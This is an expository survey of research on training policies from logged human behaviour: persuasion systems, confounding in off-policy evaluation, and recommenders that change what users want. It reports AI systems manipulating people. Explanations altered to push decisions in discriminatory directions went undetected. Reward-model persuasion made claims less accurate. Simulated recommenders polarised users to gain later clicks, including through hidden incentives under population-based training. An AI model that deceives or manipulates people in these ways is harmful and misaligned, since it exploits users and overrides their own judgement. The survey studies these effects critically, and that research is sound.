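$$\min_{e'}\ \text{loss}\big(H(x, y, e'),\, \hat y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y.$$

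The condition requires the explanation's numbers to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation, so that they don't openly contradict it. The numbers can otherwise be unrelated to how the AI reached the recommendation, and the method does not require access to the AI model.

The first test used discriminatory targets. The researchers tried to make people judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not, and that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They also tried to make people call Democratic-leaning texts biased and Republican-leaning texts unbiased, and find texts toxic when the victims were white but not when they were black. They measured fairness by comparing false positives and false negatives across groups.

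In three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw LIME or SHAP. The effect was on false positives for income and reoffending, and on false negatives for biased texts. For toxic texts, the effect on false positives was only marginally significant. Between 65 and 92 people saw the altered explanations in each task, and all groups received the same AI recommendations.

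The second test used the same method to help people, by steering them towards the decision most likely to be right, as estimated statistically from the AI's recommendation and people's independent judgements. The altered explanations significantly improved accuracy in three tasks. They made no significant difference in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The explanations were still optimised to produce a decision rather than to describe the AI's reasons.

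Li and Yin report that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal in either test. They infer this from ratings, in which people who saw altered explanations found them about as transparent, useful, understandable and satisfactory as others found LIME and SHAP, and trusted the AI about as much. Asking people directly whether anything looked wrong would have given stronger evidence. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so those who saw altered ones had no genuine one to compare them with. Still, the results show that the alterations did not make people noticeably more suspicious, which is what would matter to a company or an attacker using them.

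The user model mispredicted a third of people's decisions about biased texts, but it was still good enough to influence those decisions. It only had to capture which changes to an explanation push people toward one decision or another.

### Persuading people to leave a wildfire

People can respond in far more ways in a conversation than in a choice between two squares. In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built a system to persuade residents to evacuate as a wildfire approaches. It learned from an earlier exercise in which participants played a fire-service operator and experimenters played the residents by selecting recorded lines. For example, one resident did not want to interrupt his work, and another was stranded in a van with elderly passengers.

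Zhang and colleagues created a separate strategy for each resident, based on how operators had talked to that resident. Each strategy consisted mainly of example exchanges for a language model to follow. At each turn, DiPS uses the resident's recent messages to choose the strategy with the highest Q-value, and the language model follows it to write the reply. The Q-values come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), with a reward of 1 when the resident agrees to leave.

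Every dialogue with a given resident counts as an example of that resident's strategy, so the log does not show how the babysitter would have reacted to the strategy for the van driver. IQL avoids evaluating such unseen combinations during training. But DiPS then chooses the strategy with the highest Q-value, even if the log never pairs it with that kind of resident, which reintroduces extrapolation. In practice, the system may mostly be learning which of the original residents a new one resembles.

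The researchers compared DiPS with a plain language model and with a model that received examples from all the operators' successful dialogues. They tested all three first on residents simulated by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and then on people playing residents. Each person chose a character and talked to all three systems in random order. After several changes, the researchers ran a third experiment, again with simulated residents. The table shows how many conversations ended with the resident agreeing to leave.

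| System | First simulation | People | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Model with general examples | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |

DiPS did worst of the systems in the first simulation but best with real people. The paper reports that it succeeded with 79% of people, against 74% for the plain model, but these figures are averages across characters, so the two people who played one character count as much as the 15 who played another. In total, DiPS persuaded two more people out of 54 than the plain model did, and the standard error of the difference is about eight percentage points. The gap in the first simulation was larger, but each system had only 27 conversations. Chance could explain either result, so it might also explain the reversal.

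The simulation was still a poor guide. Its overall success rate was 74%, close to the 75% for people, but it ranked the systems differently. DiPS failed to persuade the simulated elderly woman with a dog to leave in all three attempts, but it persuaded seven of the eight people who played her. A likely problem is that the researchers had told the simulated residents to agree once the operator had dealt with their concerns, and not to keep asking for details. A plain model that answers each question politely will do well with such residents. Chen's simulated matchmaking customers also tended to be won over too easily.

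In the third experiment, the researchers gave the simulated residents firmer requirements. The van driver, for example, would now leave only if the operator offered a definite transport plan. DiPS then performed best, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that adaptive persuasion is useful in a more realistic simulation. The evidence for this is thin, because they had revised the simulator after seeing the results with people and so had partly designed it to agree with them. They had also improved DiPS by adding a written description of each strategy, including the concerns that residents were likely to have. Without these descriptions, DiPS was closer to the version that people had talked to, and it persuaded 84% of the revised residents, again behind the plain model. Settling the question would require a new test with people, which the researchers leave to future work.

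In the conversations with people, all three systems also had trouble persuading the van driver. They succeeded with only half of the people who played him, while human operators in the earlier exercise had persuaded 27 of 29 residents in that role, usually by promising to send a vehicle. In one failed conversation, the plain model kept ordering the driver to evacuate and insisted that no rescue vehicle was available, even though his passengers used walkers and wheelchairs. Overall, the systems succeeded 77% to 84% of the time when people behaved as expected, but only 47% to 60% when they made new demands or departed from the script.

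### A reward model for political persuasion

Much larger samples are available for political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models. Most of the models had instructions to move the person towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the ratings with a control group's.

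The study tested two ways of learning from past conversations. The first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points to the average effect on people's opinions, which was not statistically significant. The second used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much each reply will change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open models from the Llama family, this added 2.32 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

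A conversation can succeed because the person was easy to persuade, which may be why imitation failed. A model that copies successful conversations also copies whatever the chatbot happened to say to such people. The reward model compares different replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation, so that person's openness to persuasion affects all the replies and matters less to the choice between them. It also stays close to the original chatbot's behaviour because it can only select from replies the chatbot was already likely to write.

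The gains were smaller for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. The reward model had no detectable effect on them in the second experiment, it added 0.80 points in the third, and the combined estimate was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

As in the Choice Engineering Competition, a simple strategy devised by a person worked about as well as one learned from data. Telling a model to give people facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models information about each person added 0.43 points, though people often expect personalised persuasion to be the main danger.

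The reward model also led the open models to make about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the instructions tested, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model must have been selecting for other qualities too. In the study, the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The reward model's training target was opinion change and did not include accuracy.

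### What helps a policy transfer

These studies suggest that a user model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy trained on it will work, because the policy depends on differences between the effects of actions. The simulated residents agreed to leave as often as people did overall but favoured different systems. Li and Yin's network made many mistakes but was still useful for steering. A better check would be to run several existing policies on people and see whether the user model ranks them in the order of their actual performance. Dan and Loewenstein propose a related test for theories of human choice, which compares models by how well they can be used to shape behaviour as well as how well they fit old data.

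Learned policies also seem to work better on people when the logged actions vary. The random trustee and the randomly altered explanations gave researchers records of how similar people respond to different actions. Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned persuasion strategies to conversations at random. The data for DiPS tied each strategy to one resident, and DiPS's advantage with people is the least certain of these results. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that variation was responsible, but we would expect this pattern given the problem of support.

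Policies also had less opportunity to go wrong when they chose from a short list. The adversary with two squares had four options at each step, the trustee had five, and the persuasion reward model chose among a dozen or so ordinary replies. The adversary could also recover from a mistaken prediction, because the network updated its summary after each real choice. In the evacuation conversations, by contrast, people could ask for anything, and the systems did worst with unexpected requests.

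All these tests were short, and most of the participants were online workers earning small sums. A session consisted of 100 clicks, ten rounds of investment, 15 decisions or a few conversations. Even so, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained. But this shows only how long the effect of a single encounter can last, and a system that steers the same person every day may have different effects.

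## What goes wrong when hidden factors shaped the log?

In the investment game and the study of altered explanations, researchers chose many of the recorded actions at random. In companies' logs, an employee or a program usually chose each action for a reason. If the log leaves out a confounder, a factor that influenced both the choice and the outcome, the worse of two actions can look better.

### A message that only looks better

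Suppose the reminder app's employees choose between messages A and B for 1,000 users, of whom 200 are keen and 800 reluctant. The employees have talked to the users and can tell the two groups apart. They send B to 160 keen users and 40 reluctant ones, send A to everyone else, and don't record why.

| Message | Keen users who respond | Reluctant users who respond | Total in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
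| A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 76 of 760 (10%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
| B | 64 of 160 (40%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |

A does better with both groups, but B appears nearly three times as effective because most of the people who received it were keen. Sending everyone A would get responses from 100 keen users and 80 reluctant ones, or 18%, while sending everyone B would get 80 and 40, or 12%. The employees' mixture got 16.2%, so designers who believed the log and switched everyone to B would lower the response rate.

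The video advertisements of Ye and colleagues posed a similar puzzle, but their log recorded who liked videos, so weighting could solve it. The app's designers have only the last column of the table. Write $u$ for the hidden factor, here keenness. The log gives the first of these quantities, and the designers need the second:

$$P(r \mid a) = \sum_u P(r \mid a,u)\,P(u \mid a), \qquad P(r \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(r \mid a,u)\,P(u).$$

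The notation $do(a)$ means that somebody sets the action without regard to $u$. For message B, the first sum is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%, and the second is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

Adding more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 users cuts the standard error of B's response rate from about 3.3 percentage points to about 0.3, but the estimate stays at the wrong value of 33%.

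Better analysis of the same log can't help either, because a different explanation would produce the same log. Suppose all users are alike, each has a 33% chance of responding to B and a 12% chance of responding to A, and the employees chose at random who got which. Sending everyone B would then be a very good idea. No calculation on the log can show which explanation is true. Statisticians call such an effect *non-identifiable*.

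### Why estimated propensities hide the error

Designers who don't know how the employees chose might estimate B's propensity as 0.2, because B went to 200 of the 1,000 users. Inverse propensity weighting then counts each response to B five times, so the 66 responses become 330 and the estimate is again 33%. B's true propensity was 0.8 for keen users and 0.05 for reluctant ones. Weighting by those values counts each of the 64 responses from keen users 1.25 times and each of the two from reluctant users 20 times, which gives the correct total of 120 responses, or 12%.

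Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the size of this error. For a target policy $\pi$ that ignores the hidden factor, with $\hat\beta$ for the estimated propensity and $\beta$ for the true one, it is

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\,\pi(a)\left(\frac{1}{\hat\beta(a)} - \frac{1}{\beta(a \mid u)}\right)\right].$$

In the example, the keen responses add 64 × 3.75 = 240 and the reluctant ones subtract 2 × 15 = 30, which leaves 210 surplus responses per 1,000 users, or 21 percentage points. But using the formula requires already knowing the true propensities.

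Standard checks on a log don't catch the mistake. One check compares the propensities with how often each action occurs in the log, and they match perfectly because the designers calculated the propensities from those counts. Another tests whether the weights average 1. In the example, 200 weights of 5 and 800 weights of 0 do average 1, and Jeunen and London prove that this holds for every target policy when the propensities come from counting.

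The doubly robust estimator fails too. A model fitted to the log predicts a 33% response to B, which matches the logged responses, so the weights have no error to correct. Pessimistic training doesn't help either, because B is common in the log.

The employees in this example chose badly, since A was better for everyone, but good choices can produce the same error. Jeunen and London simulate a niche item that satisfies every user in one group and nobody in the other, and a general item that satisfies 70% of both. When the groups are equally large, showing everyone the niche item would satisfy only half of them. But if the old system usually showed it to the right people, nearly everybody who saw it was satisfied. The niche item therefore wrongly looks better in the log, unless the old system picked the wrong item for at least 30% of users. Each simulation used two million records, so a shortage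 of data did not cause the error.

### Where hidden factors come from

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that some factors are missing because recording them would be too expensive or impossible. Human judgement is a common source of hidden factors, in marketing as well as in the courtroom decisions mentioned earlier. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), firms often divide their advertising budgets according to the demand they expect. A toy company that advertises most in December will see its sales rise with its advertising, but some of that rise would have happened anyway.

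In a recommender system, a program chooses every recommendation using data that the company holds. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) that ordinary engineering still creates hidden factors. Their main example is a feature that one version of a system uses and the next version drops.

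Suppose the team behind the reminder app adds streak length to a model that had used only the hour of day. The model improves, but streak length is hard to maintain, so the team goes back to the hour alone and trains on yesterday's log as usual. Yesterday's policy used streak length to choose the messages, and streak length also affects whether people practise. Because the hour-only model ignores streak length, it is now a hidden factor, even though the company has it on file. In a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the click rate fell for a day after such a change and then recovered, because each day's model trained only on the previous day's log.

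Testing two versions side by side can prolong the problem. Suppose half of users get a policy whose model uses an extra feature, the other half get one whose model doesn't, and both models train on the combined log. The simpler model learns from choices that depended on a feature it can't use, so it does worse for as long as the test runs, and the test overstates the value of the extra feature. Training each model only on its own half of the log fixes this but leaves each with less data.

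Dividing the work between teams has a similar effect. One team may predict clicks and another predict sales after a click, using different features, and the system multiplies the two predictions to choose an advertisement. Each model then leaves out something that influenced the choices in its training data. Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the features that influenced past choices, then training a simpler policy against that model if the live system can't handle them all. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how the error arises but not how much it costs real companies.

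Recommenders also learn from behaviour that earlier recommenders caused. Jeunen and London describe work by Jadidinejad and colleagues in which the earlier system is the confounder. Suppose two videos are equally good, and 10% of people click either one in the top position but only 5% click it in the second. If an early model puts the first video on top for 90% of users, that video's click rate will be 9.5% and the other's will be 5.5%. A new model that ignores position will rate the first video nearly twice as good and put it on top for everyone. The click rates then become 10% and 5%, so the first video looks even better in the next log.

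Even a complete change of policy may not reveal the mistake. When the reminder app starts sending everyone B, the response to B drops from 33% to 12%. The designers will notice, but they may well conclude that users have tired of the message. If they check the old log, they will find that A also got 12%, and see no reason to go back to it, even though A would now get 18%.

### How large the errors are in advertising

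The best measurements of this error come from advertising, where companies have run many randomised trials that researchers can compare with estimates from ordinary records. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 trials that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. Facebook randomly split the users in each advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who could not. In the median trial, 77% of the test group saw the ad at least once.

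Comparing the two groups gives the true effect. The researchers then tried to recover the same answer from the test group alone, by comparing users who had seen the ad with users who had not. An advertiser who runs a campaign without a trial has to make the same kind of comparison. The researchers could adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity, past purchases, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond.

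They tried two methods. Propensity matching compares people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning adds a model of who will buy and combines the two predictions, much as the doubly robust estimator does. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
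|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method thus estimated the median effect on final steps at almost five times its true size. Double machine learning still came closer to the truth than a raw comparison in about four-fifths of cases, and removed at least half of the error in more than half of them. But an advertiser would have no way to know which cases those were.

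Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Each time a user opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an auction whose result depends on their bids, their remaining budgets and predictions that Facebook keeps updating. Facebook did not keep the details of each auction for later analysis, and the researchers estimate that storing them would take an immense amount of space. The 5,000 facts they had about users described them well but didn't fully explain why one user saw an ad and a similar user didn't. Most of these facts also predated the campaign, but people who spend more time online during a campaign are more likely both to see the ad and to buy.

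The trials covered large campaigns by advertisers who had chosen to experiment, so the errors may differ elsewhere. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) found similar errors in a smaller set of 15 Facebook trials. In half of them, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

Search advertising has the same problem. Someone who searches for "eBay" is probably already on the way to the site, so eBay's ad may not have caused a purchase that follows a click on it. *Close Enough?* cites experiments at eBay by Blake and colleagues (2015), which showed that companies relying on non-experimental estimates can badly misjudge how much to spend on search ads.

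### Randomising some of the actions

The most dependable remedy is to randomise some of the choices. If the reminder app had 100,000 users, it could send A or B by coin toss to 10,000 of them and let employees choose for the rest. Among the randomised users, the difference in response rates would be about six points with a standard error of 0.7, enough to show clearly that A is better. These users would respond at a rate of 15% instead of 16.2%, which would lower the overall rate by only about 0.12 points. The app must record which choices were random so that they can be analysed separately from the employees' choices.

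Ye and colleagues combine a large old log with a few live experiments. They run a bandit algorithm on the log until it runs out of suitable records, then continue with live users. In their advertising example, with 10,000 new users and a dollar per click, this method earned an expected $894 of a possible $900, compared with $840 for a live test that did not use the log.

The method assumes that no hidden factor shaped the log. If one did, the old records can outweigh the new evidence for a long time. In the reminder example, after $n$ live messages, B's expected average over old and new records is

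$$\frac{66 + 0.12\,n}{200 + n} = 0.12 + \frac{42}{200+n},$$

which stays above A's logged rate of 12% however large $n$ becomes. An algorithm that always picked the message with the higher average would tend to stay with B. Ye and colleagues use algorithms that deliberately try neglected options, so they would eventually discover A's real rate, but the log would have slowed them down instead of helping.

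### Using accidents as experiments

When a company can't randomise, something else may have changed people's treatment for reasons unrelated to how they would respond. Statisticians call this an *instrumental variable*. For example, a software fault in the reminder app might turn every B into an A on random days. On normal days 16.2% of users respond, and on faulty days 18% do. The fault changes the message for only 20% of users, so getting A instead of B must raise their response rate by 1.8/0.2 = 9 percentage points on average.

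This gets the direction right without anyone knowing who is keen. But the nine points apply only to the users whose message changed, who were mostly keen, and the average difference over all users is six points. The method also assumes that the fault affected users only by changing their message. If it also slowed the app down, the calculation would wrongly attribute some users' giving up to message A.

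Gordon and colleagues relied on this reasoning in their trials because many people in the test group never saw the ad. Assignment to the test group could serve as the instrument because it was random and could affect purchases only by making the ad available. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) extends the idea to evaluating policies. Merkov and colleagues think that instruments do not suit recommenders, where a program made every past choice from recorded information, and that engineers should adjust for that information instead. This works only if the company has kept that information, which Facebook had not done for its auctions.

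### Bounding the hidden factor

Without any assumptions, an estimate from the reminder log could be far off. The 800 users who received A might all have ignored B or all have responded to it, so the response rate for "always send B" could be anywhere from 6.6% to 86.6%.

*Sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden factor. A common version limits how far the true odds of an action can differ from the estimated odds:

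$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta(a \mid u)\,/\,(1-\beta(a \mid u))}{\hat\beta(a)\,/\,(1-\hat\beta(a))} \;\le\; \Gamma .$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden factor. With $\Gamma = 2$, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds that someone received B. Taking the lowest and highest estimates that fit both the limit and the log gives these ranges:

| Assumed limit $\Gamma$ | Always send A | Always send B |
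|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 33% |
| 2 | 11–14% | 20–59% |
| 16 | 10–29% | 8–83% |

The ranges first meet at $\Gamma = 2.75$. At any lower limit, B comes out as the better message. The employees' choices correspond to a limit of 16, because a keen user's odds of getting B were 4 to 1, while the odds inferred from the log are 1 to 4. At that limit, the ranges contain the true values but are too wide to show which message is better. The log contains no information about which limit to use, so people who know how the choices were made have to decide.

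*PUID* (2026) describes a way to train a recommender against such ranges. An adversary picks the worst propensities within the limit, and the recommender is trained to do well despite them. This protects against hidden factors as strong as the designers expected, but the recommender would still choose B if they had set $\Gamma$ at 2.

Hidden factors are harder to handle when actions come in sequences. If a hidden factor makes each evening's weight 10% too large, the combined weight after ten evenings is about 2.6 times what it should be. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) shows that even slight confounding can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The paper's bounds assume that the hidden factor influences only one decision in the sequence. That assumption might hold in a hospital where a doctor's first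 impression decides the initial treatment and fixed rules govern the rest, but it wouldn't hold for employees who choose a message every evening.

### Modelling the hidden factor

A more ambitious remedy is to build the hidden factor into a user model. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) does this for DiDi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Each day, DiDi recommends programs to its drivers to help them complete more orders. Drivers also react to things DiDi doesn't record, such as special events.

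The simulator has three parts, which imitate the platform, the drivers and the hidden factor. At each step the platform part recommends a program, the hidden part produces an influence, and the driver part responds to both. Nobody can check the hidden part directly against data, so the researchers train it together with the driver part. Another network learns to tell simulated records from real ones, and the simulator improves by making that harder.

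Shang and colleagues then trained a recommendation policy in the simulator and tested it on real drivers in three cities. Drivers under the new policy completed 11.74% more orders and earned 8.71% more than drivers under DiDi's existing policy. These large gains don't show that modelling the hidden factor was responsible, because no real drivers received a policy trained without it. The simulator with the hidden part fitted new records much better than the same method without it. It also predicted the trend in drivers' income better, but was slightly worse on the trend in orders.

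The simulator may not remove confounding, because its hidden part receives only recorded information, namely the driver's situation and the recommended program. In the reminder example, such a hidden part could learn that message B usually goes with keen users, and the simulator would then match the log perfectly by predicting a 33% response to B. The method roughly recovered the hidden factor in the researchers' artificial test, but that factor was a fixed function of recorded quantities. An employee's private knowledge of who is keen would be harder to recover. Many different hidden factors fit the same log, so recovering one requires an assumption about its form.

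### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

Hidden factors can also mislead a model while it is acting. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) studied sequence models (such as language models), which learn to predict how a record continues. Such a model can act by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it, but this goes wrong if the expert had information that the model lacks.

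The paper's simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model acts on its own, it lacks this information and picks a box at random. Because the opened box always contained the prize in the recordings, the model then predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half.

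A model that imitated the reminder app's employees would make the same mistake. With no data on who is keen, it would send B to a random 20% of users. In the log, 80% of the users who got B were keen, so the model's estimate of the probability that a user is keen would jump from 20% to 80% as soon as it sent B. If the user ignored the message, the estimate would fall only to 72%, when it should be 14%. The next evening, the model would send B to that user with a probability of 59% instead of 15%.

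The correction is to leave the model's own choice out of the evidence. An observer watching an informed employee should use the first of these formulas, and a model that made the choice itself should use the second:

$$P(u \mid a, r) \propto P(u)\,P(a \mid u)\,P(r \mid a,u), \qquad P(u \mid do(a), r) \propto P(u)\,P(r \mid a,u).$$

Ortega and colleagues tried both formulas on a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time. They show three runs with each formula. With the first, the model settled on a wrong machine in two runs, and in one of those it never tried the best machine. With the second, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs.

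In a conversation, the model's actions are its own sentences. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined exchange in which a restaurant's chatbot says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time it is asked. The same mechanism could affect a sales chatbot that guesses, without evidence, that a customer is interested and then treats its own enthusiastic reply as evidence for the guess. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the other person's messages reveal most of the information the model needs.

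Ortega and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary confounding because it arises even when a model predicts the recordings perfectly. Training can prevent it if an expert can say what they would have done in each situation the model reaches. A fixed log can't supply those answers. Once the model sends A where the employee sent B, the rest of that user's record no longer applies, and another record that begins with A may come from a different kind of user. Ortega and colleagues point out that this would be true even of a log containing every possible sequence of actions and responses.

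## Do recommender systems learn to change what their users want?

A recommender's earlier recommendations may already have changed the people its log describes. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes a passage from the book *Human Compatible* in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system that maximises clicks does best by changing people further, making their preferences more predictable so that it can give them items they are likely to click on.

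The argument that recommender systems learn to change what their users want combines three claims: that feeds influence people, that a system rewarded for engagement has an incentive to exploit this influence, and that a deployed system has learned to do so. Each claim needs different evidence, because media can influence people without a trained algorithm, as newspapers did, and a recommender can have an incentive that it never learns to act on. Simulations show several ways a recommender could come to change its users without being instructed to, but they don't show whether any real one has.

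### Rewarding long-term engagement

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term *user tampering* for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a point for each click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender keeps count of the articles and clicks for each source, but it has no direct information about the user's opinions. Users start with these chances of clicking:

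| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The recommendations also change the users. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Left-wing articles have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing articles. The centrist user doesn't change.

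Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average from the strong left user. If the recommender showed four right-wing articles first, it would probably get no clicks on them, but the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles would reach the 75% limit. The remaining 26 articles, all left-wing, would then get 19.5 clicks on average. A system that counted only the next click would never show a right-wing article first, because the user would have a 10% chance of clicking on it, compared with 40% for a left-wing article.

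Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning program that gave later clicks almost as much weight as immediate ones. With left-wing users, the trained policy began with mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the kind of user. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for roughly the second quarter of the session, and mainly left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user articles that user already liked. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training population.

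A much cruder policy earned about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that safer policies were available, yet training produced a tampering policy every time they repeated it. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the cruder policy also polarised its users by accident. The similar scores therefore don't show that a policy could earn that many clicks without changing its users.

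The result depends heavily on how the simulated users behave. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more partisan, and they say that their version greatly simplifies it. Their users never get bored, leave the site or become more moderate, so the program loses only a few clicks by polarising them. If opposing articles softened people's views, the strategy would lose clicks and training would not favour it. The program could also train on simulated users as often as it needed to. A recommender trained on a log would have to learn the effect from old records, which might contain few left-wing users who had seen several right-wing articles in a row.

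Designers could also reward such changes on purpose. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with incentives to manipulate political beliefs, but says the work is not meant to prove that this is happening now.

### Selecting among short-sighted systems

Training a recommender only to get the next click doesn't reward it for changing its users in ways that make later clicks easier to get. But if a company trains many such recommenders, some will happen to change users in this way. If the company then keeps the ones that do best over several months, it will tend to keep those.

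Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of selection. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and they show that a change in the training method can reveal it. Their main test is a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
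|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but it reduces the next step's reward by a full point. A program that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. When Krueger and colleagues trained programs for immediate reward alone, nearly all learned to defect, as intended.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each one was still training for immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate had higher scores, so the procedure copied them.

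This happened even when the procedure compared learners on the reward from a single step. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is already receiving the benefit when the comparison takes place. The same correlation led an ordinary Q-learning program, trained without a population, to keep cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system.

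Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with several types of user. Showing a user an article in the top position always increased that user type's interest in the article's topic, and users came back more often the more they liked the top article. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the training procedure selected among them by accuracy. Compared with training without selection, this made the predictions more accurate, and both users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Interests also changed further. After a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left, which makes clicks easier to predict.

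The researchers designed the simulated users to change with or without selection, so the experiment shows only that selection increased the change. It did so only when the recommenders' accuracy was above 60%. Below that level, selection caused less change than ordinary training. The researchers also tried rotating the recommenders among separate copies of the site, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This removed most of the cooperation in the small game but did not work well in the news simulation, so selection for long-run benefits may not fully explain the extra change.

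Companies do something similar when they compare versions of a recommender on live users and keep the winner. Each version usually has its own group of users during a test, so a version that changes its users also benefits from the change. But slow changes have little time to improve a version's results in a test lasting a week or two, and selection can favour such changes only if some versions cause more of them than others. Krueger and colleagues used only toy environments, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

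### Narrowing without any planning

A recommender can also narrow people's tastes by repeating whatever has worked so far, with no long-term reward and no selection. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at each step. The user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. After each showing, the interest changes:

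$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks,} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each item has its own $\delta$ between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicking on an item makes the user like it more if $\delta$ is positive and less if it is negative.

An item with $\delta = 0.01$ and a starting interest of 1 initially gets a click 73% of the time. After 500 showings, the interest has typically risen to about 5 and the user clicks more than 99% of the time. For a similar item that starts at −1, the click rate falls from 27% to below 1%. Early differences in taste therefore grow even if the recommender only shows the item.

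Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Four soon narrowed their recommendations to the five items with the strongest reinforcement, and the user's interests narrowed too. The fifth, which chose items at random, also made interests more extreme, but much more slowly. In this model, interests become more extreme because of the user's own psychology, and the recommender affects how quickly this happens. A constant supply of new items, combined with continued random exploration, slowed this the most.

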